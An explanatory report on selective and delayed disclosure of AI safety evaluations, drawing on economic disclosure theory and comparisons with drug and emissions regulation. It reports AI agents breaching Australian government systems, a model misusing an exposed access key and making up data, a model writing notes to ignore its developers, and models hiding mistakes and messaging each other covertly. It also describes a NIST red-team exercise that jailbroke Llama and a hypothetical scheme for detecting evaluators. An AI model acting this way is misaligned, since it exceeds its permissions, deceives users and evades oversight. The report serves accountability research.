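Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and their authors thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra supports that impression, since it included warning thresholds beside several biology scores. But a sample of unusually detailed reports probably makes the industry look better than it was in 2025. Reed and colleagues note that some companies had not published reports on their flagship models, or had said too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

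### Can software find tests that nobody reported?

STREAM takes hours of expert reading, so Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work in *Evaluation Cards*. Their system collects published results from many sources and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The missing setting was usually the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

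The system had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In these cases, the third parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none. Not every gap is the fault of whoever ran the test, because some results came from public rankings that may not have recorded the settings. A missing temperature setting is also far less serious than a missing dangerous-capability test.

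The system is less useful for finding suppressed results. It can detect that a published score lacks a temperature setting because the score's record has an empty field, but a test whose result nobody published has no record. Ghosh and colleagues observe that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations, which makes the resulting gaps extremely hard to define. Their wider framework includes items on pilot runs, pre-registration and the process behind a report, but they left decisions made before or during a test out of the automatic checks because such decisions seldom leave a public trace.

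They suggest linking each result to a pre-registered plan instead. If a plan listed ten tests and the report gave seven results, readers would know that three were missing. The system has a space for this link, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, so readers currently can't use the system to find tests that were planned but never reported. Because the space is new, this doesn't show that nobody pre-registers AI evaluations.

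Comparing several organisations' results can reveal selective reporting, but 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one organisation. Where different organisations had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for random variation. Still, a reader who has only one organisation's score usually can't tell whether another would have got a quite different one.

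### A government report that never came out

Governments also keep evaluation results private. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform for building models, a video avatar generator and an AI security product.

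The researchers found 139 new ways to get round the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vague to use.

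NIST finished a report but had not published it when *The Decoder* wrote about it in 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent agency, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

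The sources agree that the report exists and hasn't been made public, but they disagree on why. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. This makes it less likely that the change of government fully explains the decision, though the same person compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change. The allegation of political motives is credible but unproven.

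In July 2025 the administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of testing. The plan also ordered changes to the NIST guidance, including removing the terms "misinformation" and "climate change". The report contained evidence on which parts of the guidance worked, but the public could not use it to judge these changes. Company representatives had attended the exercise, so the companies could start fixing their products, while their customers had no warning of the problems.

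The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. Carvao reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet released. It has published few of the results. In December 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1. CAISI has also said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed.

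Testing models without publishing the results is better than not testing them, because developers learn about the flaws and officials learn what the models can do. But people outside the government can't tell whether CAISI found the unpublished results reassuring or alarming, or whether a developer released a model despite a warning. Carvao argues that Congress should set clear rules for such testing that protect trade secrets but require some public reporting.

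China's equivalent, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), publishes more often but usually does not say which company earned which score. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the government research institute released these anonymous safety results every quarter. At the end of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that handle images as well as text. Readers could learn how Chinese models were doing in general but could not use the results to choose a safer one. CAICT relies on an industry alliance to get developers to take part, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. Anonymity may be what persuades them. But CAICT has released full results for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

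### Incidents that became public months later

Delay is easier to measure if there are separate dates for when something happened, when the developer found out and when it told the public. Some of the best-dated examples concern incidents rather than evaluation results. They show how long a company can take to disclose bad news about a model, but they don't show that OpenAI held back a test score.

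In June 2026, OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites and systems without permission. The incidents did not become public until late September, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached the portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. In the roughly three months before the announcement, OpenAI had to discover the breach, investigate it and tell the Australian authorities. Published accounts give dates for the breach and the announcement but not for these steps. OpenAI has much more to explain if it found out in June than if it found out in September.

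Another episode became public only because outsiders found it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-neglected German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

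OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, along with reports on six other cases from the previous six months. In one, a model found an access key exposed online and used it without permission to look for revenue data. When this failed, the model made up the figures and attributed them to the website it had been asked to use. In another, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions in its working notes to ignore its developers' messages. Other models hid mistakes, uploaded files to the public internet or left messages for each other in an internal storage system.

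According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI discovered two of these cases before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published its reports on them after the release.

| Case | Happened | Insiders knew | Public knew | Decision in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST exercise (evaluation) | October 2024 | October 2024 | 2025, through unnamed sources | US plan to change NIST's guidance, July 2025 |
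| Exposed access key (incident) | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |
| Instructions to ignore developers (incident) | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |
| Australian government systems (incident) | June 2026 | No published date | Late September 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |

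OpenAI reported the first of its two dated cases 114 days after discovering it, and the second after 38 days. Neither delay shows that OpenAI was waiting for the launch, since the models were internal and working out why a model misbehaved takes time. But a customer deciding in early September whether to give an OpenAI agent access to company files would have wanted to know that other OpenAI models had used someone else's access key and uploaded files without permission.

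### Do OpenAI's disclosures count in its favour?

The six reports are evidence that developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad, because they describe embarrassing cases that nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about. OpenAI also gave rates for one type of misbehaviour. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.15% of the working notes it monitored contained instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour, compared with 0.27% during the training of Astra. Readers can use such figures to check whether later models improve, and OpenAI would find it awkward to stop publishing them.

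The new framework should also shorten delays. Mediafax reports that it lets OpenAI publish a case before finding the cause or a remedy, which removes a common reason for waiting. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. This could help because a company can't disclose problems its managers don't know about.

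There are reasons not to give OpenAI too much credit. It promised the framework a day after outsiders exposed an episode it had kept quiet. It also chose which cases to publish. OpenAI called them an initial set rather than a comprehensive account, the Turkish outlet Anews reported, and cautioned that they don't show how often its models misbehave. The comparison between Sol and Astra favours the newer product, which OpenAI had just put on sale.

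OpenAI gave a good reason for publishing the reports when it wrote that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints*. The reports partly meet that standard, since outsiders can read OpenAI's account of six cases but can't search its records for others.

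### When is there a good reason to withhold a result?

The main reasons for secrecy are the risk of misuse, unfixed security flaws and trade secrets. These usually justify leaving out only part of a report. For example, OpenAI disclosed the two zero-days that Astra used but left out the details.

A useful test is to ask what harm someone could do with each withheld item. If harm is plausible, the next question is whether a less revealing version would still let readers judge the result. A developer can replace the name of a virus, give a range instead of an exact figure, or describe a type of attack without the working prompt. The developer should also say when the reason for withholding the item will no longer apply.

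Withholding the NIST report would pass this test only in part. Publishing 139 working attacks in October 2024 would have been reckless, and some might still work on old copies of Llama, which Meta can't update on other people's computers. But NIST could have published the number of attacks, the types of weakness and its findings about the guidance without helping attackers. Withholding these to avoid political embarrassment, if that was the reason, would not pass the test.

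CAISI has more reason to withhold results on an unreleased model, because they could reveal the product to competitors. That reason mostly disappears once the model is on sale. CAISI could then publish a summary that leaves out any flaws the developer hasn't yet fixed.

Many of the details missing from model reports have nothing to do with security. Google DeepMind, for example, could have taken human experts' scores from published papers. A developer can name the version it tested, the number of attempts and the date it learned the result without helping a terrorist or giving away much to a competitor. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers omit such details because several teams put the reports together under intense time pressure. A checklist would easily solve that problem, and a developer that had one and still left out the easy items could less convincingly blame time pressure.

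Elicitation methods are harder to disclose, because the prompts and tools that draw out a dangerous ability may be hazardous and commercially valuable. But readers need these details to judge whether a low score shows that the model lacks the ability. In such cases, STREAM recommends that the developer show the full details to an independent organisation, such as a government safety institute, and include that organisation's statement in the model report. Reed and colleagues suggest that the statement should confirm that the elicitation followed best practice.

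An independent organisation's approval of test results is better evidence than the developer's own assurance, but it covers only what the organisation saw. If a developer ran ten tests and showed it seven, the organisation could honestly approve all seven without knowing about the other three. To notice that any were missing, it would need access to the developer's test logs or a list of planned tests written before testing began.

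## What can be inferred from silence or from good news?

Suppose a developer releases an AI model without publishing any result on whether it can help make a biological weapon. The result may have been bad, or nobody may have run the test. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do. In the simplest case, buyers should assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. AI evaluation seldom meets the conditions for that conclusion, but a reader can still work out roughly how suspicious to be.

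### Why silence should give a bad result away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty.

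The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, higher scores mean safer models, and everyone knows that each developer has a score. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 is better off publishing. The silent group then has scores from 0 to 0.5, and readers lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

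Grossman chose conditions that favour secrecy, with a seller who has no competitors and will never deal with the same buyers again, yet the seller still discloses everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. In both cases, the seller discloses because buyers are suspicious, and no law is needed beyond a ban on lying.

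In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed research on disclosure, mainly in healthcare, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not occur in real markets.

### Which assumptions fail for AI?

The assumption that everyone knows the developer has a result fails most clearly. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model failed a test or was never tested, as with most of the Chinese models that SemiAnalysis reviewed, so they have no good reason to assume the worst.

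Unravelling also requires results that others can verify. Grossman's buyers can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to the number he stated. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they usually can't repeat a private bioweapons test or get a version of the model without refusal training.

Readers must also know how many results there are. Milgrom's buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also found that when a buyer has time for only a few results, the salesman reports his best ones. If a developer reports scores of 80, 85 and 90 from ten comparable tests, only a reader who knows there were ten can infer that the other seven scores were 80 or lower. Milgrom suggested studying cases in which buyers can't verify the number of results but did not pursue the idea.

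Readers also have to know what to ask. Grossman accepts that a disclosure law may help when a product, such as a house, has so many possible defects that buyers have "literally no idea of what to ask". AI models fit this description well. In early 2026, few customers would have thought to ask whether a model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers.

The theory also depends on everyone agreeing which results are good. A high score for cyberattack skills attracts some customers and alarms regulators, so a developer that withholds its score might be hiding a weak product or a dangerous one.

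Grossman says his conclusion no longer holds if disclosure is costly. Publishing a score costs almost nothing, but publishing the prompts behind it could help attackers or competitors. Hotz and Xiao show that even when disclosure is free, firms with good products may keep quiet about quality if better-informed customers would shop around more and force prices down.

Finally, readers have to care enough to punish silence. Someone who buys an apple box bears the whole loss if it is empty. But most of the harm from a model that helps with cyberattacks would fall on other people, so a customer might not pay less for a model whose developer has published no cyber tests. Regulators have more reason to care, but a developer risks little by staying silent if regulators have no power to act on their suspicions.

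### When readers don't know whether a test exists

The main assumption fails when investors can't be sure that a manager has any information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news, so some bad news stays hidden.

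To apply this to the safety scores, let p be the chance that a developer has a result, and assume that this chance does not depend on how safe its model is. Developers with scores below some threshold t stay silent. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t must equal the average true score of all the silent developers. Some of them have no result, and their models average 0.5. The others have results between 0 and t, which average t/2. Weighting the two groups by size gives

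t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

and solving for t gives

t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p.

If p is 50%, t is 0.41. If p is 90%, t is 0.24.

| Chance that a developer has a result | Scores that stay hidden | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

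If there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the test, about seven in ten silent developers have nothing to hide, and it would be unfair to accuse them all of suppression. If the chance is 99%, nine in ten are hiding something. Readers should therefore estimate how likely it is that the developer ran the test before drawing conclusions from its silence.

The likelihood that an AI developer ran a given test varies greatly from test to test. It is high if the developer's policy requires the test, or if the developer reported the same test for its previous model. OpenAI's policy requires it to assess cyber capabilities, so a system card for a leading OpenAI model with no cyber results would be a bad sign. Missing results for a small variant of an open model are weaker evidence, because many developers probably never test such variants separately. A developer can also have an innocent reason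 for dropping a familiar test, such as saturation, but it can easily say so.

Developers that hide results make those that never tested worse off. At a p of 50%, the untested models average 0.5, but readers credit them with only 0.41. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms that never tested would like to prove they have no result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify this, because it couldn't be sure of finding a hidden result.

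Silence can also become normal. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a market in which the owner of an asset can pay for a test before selling it. In one stable outcome, nobody pays, buyers treat silence as "no news", and the asset sells for its average value. Something similar may happen with AI models if hardly anyone publishes safety results. A developer that stays silent then looks like all the others and has little reason to pay for a test.

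A developer that is silent today may also be waiting for another result. *Not Only What but also When* extends Dye's theory to a manager who may receive two pieces of information at different times and must decide when to release each. It gives the example of a drug company with early trial results. A developer with one mediocre score has a similar reason to wait, since it could publish that score together with a better one if it gets one next month. Silence on launch day is therefore weaker evidence than silence a year later, though by then customers have decided whether to buy.

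### Can compulsory disclosure reduce testing?

Even if developers had to publish every result they have, their silence could still be hard to interpret, because a developer can avoid publishing a bad result by never running the test.

Suppose half of all developers have a safety result, and each 0.01 of perceived safety is worth $100,000 in sales. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so readers will rate its safety at 0.586 on average, compared with 0.414 for a developer that doesn't test. Testing therefore raises perceived safety by about 0.172 on average, which is worth about $1.7 million in sales.

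Suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have, and everyone obeys. A developer that tests will score 0.5 on average. Readers will also assume a score of 0.5 for a developer that doesn't test, because they know it isn't hiding anything. Testing no longer increases sales on average, so a developer that cares only about sales won't pay for it.

Compulsory disclosure thus discourages testing in two ways. It prevents a developer from hiding a bad result, and it removes suspicion from developers that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell proved that, in their model, a test is always worth less to a firm under compulsory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, provided the firm doesn't have to pay for harm its product causes. The test is still worth something because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. In one standard case, where demand falls in a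 straight line as the price rises, the firm gains only half of what the test is worth to society, so too few firms will test.

The effect can appear even when testing is free. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers will assume that a seller who claims not to have tested is hiding a bad result, so he might as well test and publish. A disclosure law makes his claim believable, because a seller who hides a result risks punishment.

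Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can serve the public better. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and more published good news, but bad news stays hidden. For dangerous AI capabilities, the hidden bad news probably matters more than the extra tests and good news, because bad news is what would lead a regulator to delay a release. Polinsky and Shavell also count only harm to buyers, not to bystanders.

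But their firms can't use a test result to make the product safer. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability can add safeguards without telling anyone. If a disclosure law discourages testing, the public loses that protection as well as the information.

Under a duty to test, a developer can no longer choose to remain ignorant. If it must both test and publish, a developer that says "we have no result" is admitting that it broke the law. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would do no harm to testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but that regulators know too little to do so. For example, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. An AI developer could similarly meet a duty to test for cyberattack skills by making a few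 weak attempts, then truthfully publish a low score. The duty therefore needs to cover how thoroughly developers try to elicit a skill, as well as which skills they test.

Enforcement also depends on finding out what the developer knows. A government can, for example, demand documents and question staff under oath, which a private auditor cannot. But tougher penalties may not help. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages, or a better chance of being caught, made the seller disclose less often. The likely explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to the government would not have that effect, because it gives buyers nothing.

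A disclosure law can also produce too much disclosure. Grossman warned that if sellers must reveal every "material" fact, they will publish huge amounts of information to protect themselves from lawsuits, and buyers will struggle to find what matters. He concluded that no disclosure law is needed when disclosure is free and buyers know what to ask, but urged "extreme caution" in applying that conclusion elsewhere. Many of his assumptions fail for AI, so his conclusion is a poor argument against AI disclosure laws.

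### How much does a reported pass show?

Good news can also mislead readers who don't know how many tests the developer ran. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. If each takes the test once, 40 dangerous models and 760 safe ones pass. A model that passes has a 40 in 800, or 5%, chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the test.

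Now suppose developers may run up to three independent tests and report only a pass. A dangerous model has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of failing all three, so about 49% of the dangerous models, or 98 of 200, get a pass to report. Nearly all 800 safe models do too. The chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous is then about 98 in 898, or 11%, more than double the chance after a single test whose result is always reported.

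Each developer in this example can truthfully say that its model passed a safety test. A reader who saw the whole record would put the risk at about 0.2% for a model that passed all three tests and about 93% for one that failed twice and then passed. If each developer publishes only one pass, the two models look equally safe.

Developers with no pass to report stay silent. If every developer tests, the silent ones have about 102 of the 1,000 models, and practically all of those are dangerous. If only half of developers test, silence is much harder to interpret. The silent developers then have 500 untested models, 100 of them dangerous, and another 51 dangerous models that failed all three tests. About 27% of their models are dangerous, not far above the 20% a reader would assume with no information.

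The tests may also be correlated, so that a model that passes one is likely to pass the others for the same reason, such as testers never having given it a certain tool. In the extreme case, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so extra attempts don't help the developer find a pass, and the risk after a reported pass stays at 5%. An intermediate case would be a 50% chance that all the runs give the same result and a 50% chance that they are independent.

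| Tests allowed | Risk after a reported pass, independent runs | Risk after a reported pass, partly correlated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |

With enough independent tests, almost every dangerous model passes one, so readers learn almost nothing from a reported pass. Correlation between test results limits this problem, just as it limits the gain from picking the best of many variants. A developer that wants a pass therefore gains more from changing the prompts, the scaffold or the test itself than from repeating the same run.

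Correlation also makes a full record of passes less reassuring. Three independent passes reduce the risk to about 0.2%, but three partly correlated passes reduce it only to about 3%. If the repeats always match the first run, the risk stays at 5% however many passes the developer reports.

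## How does AI evaluation differ from drug, chemical and vehicle testing?

Drug, pesticide and car companies also test their own products, and governments have spent more than a century trying to stop them from distorting the results. Governments wrote most of the rules just after scandals. The rules work best where a regulator can keep a product off the market, and less well where the only threat is a fine. The rules would be harder to apply to AI models, which change after testing, come out every few weeks and have no agreed tests.

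### Rules that followed scandals

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, ran a large share of America's animal safety tests under contract to the companies whose products it tested. In 1976 an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became suspicious of its data. Investigators found that staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Some records used "TBD" to mean "too badly decomposed". A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983, but by then regulators had relied on the laboratory's studies for years.

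The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice. A laboratory must write a protocol before each study, put one named scientist in charge and have a separate quality-assurance unit check the work. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and add the date and the reason. The laboratory must also keep its raw data and show them to government inspectors. These rules make fabrication much harder to hide, but a laboratory can follow all of them and still run a study that is unlikely to detect harm.

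Standard protocols reduce that problem. Since 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published guidelines for testing chemicals. They cover details such as how many animals to use, how long to expose them and what to measure. Member countries accept each other's results if the laboratory followed both the guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. A company therefore has less freedom to choose a study too small or too short to find anything.

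American law also requires companies to report some bad news without being asked. In the early 1970s, makers of vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic, kept quiet about experiments in which it caused cancer in animals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that learns its chemical may pose a substantial risk must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Pesticide makers must also report harmful effects they discover after registering a product.

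Many companies did not comply, as DuPont's settlement over C8 illustrates. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that came forward, and they handed over more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports. The duty covers only what a company already knows, so it may discourage testing, as other compulsory disclosure rules can.

Drug law goes further by requiring approval before sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. For most drugs, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 only let the United States government inspect them and remove them once they were on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide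 had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

### What did the FDA know about antidepressants?

Companies that want a drug approved must register their trials with the FDA and state in advance exactly how they will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards they submit the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. A company can't easily hide a failed trial from the FDA or switch to a different outcome that looks better.

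The FDA's files gave researchers a complete list of trials to compare with the published ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The researchers found 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article about each one.

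| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journal articles presented 48 of the 51 published trials as positive, or 94%. The FDA judged 37 of those 51 trials positive, or 73%, and 38 of all 74 trials, or 51%. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and articles that presented unsuccessful trials as successes raised it to 94%.

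In the 11 trials behind those articles, the drug had not done significantly better than a placebo on the main outcome named in the protocol. The articles emphasised a different, favourable result. Nine left out the main outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which measure how much better patients did on a drug than on a placebo, relative to how much patients' results vary. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals. Even fluoxetine (Prozac), whose trials were all published, had an effect about 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published results, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

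The researchers could not tell whether companies and scientists had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA had the full record when it approved the drugs, while doctors relied on a published record that made the drugs look much better. For the eight oldest drugs, Turner's team had to use paper copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained under freedom of information law. If only a government sees the results of AI tests, customers could be in the same position as those doctors.

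### Did public registration help?

The public can learn that a clinical trial exists from public registries, but not from its registration with the FDA. These registries became much more important after 2004, when leading medical journals announced that they would reject trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A 2007 law then required public registration for many American trials.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that reporting had improved for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals accurately reported seven, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals overstated the average effect by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs,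 and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Registration seems to have mattered for the trials on their list. Twenty-two of the 30 have a public registry number, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form. Of the eight without a number, six were never published. Registration may not be the cause, though, because the unregistered trials were probably older, from a time when fewer people expected companies to publish failures.

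Registration did not prevent spin. Two registered trials had failed, and their results appeared only in a combined analysis that handled dropouts differently and found a positive result. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role in the overall improvement, although they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it without the rules.

### Do companies obey the reporting rules?

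The 2007 law also requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year. A sponsor is the company, university or other organisation responsible for a trial. According to a press release from the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under this requirement have no results on the site. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

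The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, reprinted from Undark, cites an analysis in which as many as 59% of the trials missed the reporting deadline, a figure that includes both late and missing results. In Europe, a study not yet peer-reviewed found that about half of trials were not reported on time. The American law covers just under a quarter of all trials, so even perfect compliance would leave large gaps.

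The FDA can seek fines of $10,000 a day but has never imposed one. By one estimate, it could have collected more than $120 billion. It sent its first formal notice more than a decade after Congress passed the law, giving a drug company 30 days to post a summary (Cochrane US, *FDA Enforces Trial Transparency Regulation*). Undark counted only eight such notices since 2017. The two most recent went to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

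The FDA's commissioner blamed companies for suppressing bad results, and some companies have done so. SmithKline Beecham concealed evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. But a missing result does not prove suppression, whether it is from a drug trial or an AI safety test. There are more ordinary explanations for many of the missing trial results. A researcher may change laboratories without writing up a study, or a company may lose interest in a product. The FDA's list also included publicly funded trials, whose sponsors have no share price that a bad result could lower.

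Companies also owe the FDA studies they promised to run after approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found that hundreds were behind schedule. RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes more reassuring research, which found that companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results. Both findings can be true, because a study can finish years late. Carpenter and Ezell cite an earlier count of 85 studies promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises and sent the FDA results for eight more.

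Companies therefore seem to supply data far more reliably when they need approval than after they have it, when the product is already earning money. This is some of the best evidence for giving a regulator the power to block a release.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a model in the United States. The main emissions test takes place in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds and stops that lasts about half an hour. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test from the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

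The laboratory measurements were genuine, so an inspector who compared them with the raw data would have found nothing wrong. The fixed public protocol even helped Volkswagen, because its engineers knew what to detect. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and confessed only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. The EPA then told carmakers that it would add road tests, and an official said the agency would not reveal what they were.

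An AI developer could run a similar scheme without putting any software in the product. Many outside testers use a model through an account on the developer's servers. The developer can recognise the account and could send its requests to a variant with stronger filters. Nobody appears to have caught a developer doing this to a safety evaluator. Testers can check by buying access anonymously and comparing the answers, much as the researchers did by testing the cars on the road. This check doesn't work for tests with safeguards switched off, because the developer has to grant that access.

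### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the differences in the table are matters of degree. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, and carmakers run most of their own certification tests.

| | Drugs, chemicals and cars | AI models | How this helps a developer distort results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Regulators set the protocol or review it in advance | Developers mostly choose their own tasks, prompts and scaffolds | It can choose a setup that produces the result it wants |
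| Product | A molecule stays the same after approval | Developers update models, and customers fine-tune them or add tools | It can publish results for a variant that few people use |
| Speed | Drug trials usually take years | Leading companies release models every few weeks or months | It can decide on release before a thorough study finishes |
| Purpose | A drug treats particular diseases | One model can write software, answer medical questions and find security flaws | It can report the uses in which the model does well |
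| Publication | Companies can usually describe their methods safely | Some test questions and prompts could help attackers | It can cite security when it withholds an embarrassing detail |
| Control | Hospitals and inspected laboratories do much of the testing, and regulators can get raw data | The developer often owns the model, the logs and the test | It can discard a run without anyone outside noticing |

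The difference in control may matter most for suppression. A drug trial involves doctors, patients, ethics committees and often several hospitals, so many people know it took place. An AI developer's staff can test a model in an afternoon on company computers, and the only record may be a log that the company controls.

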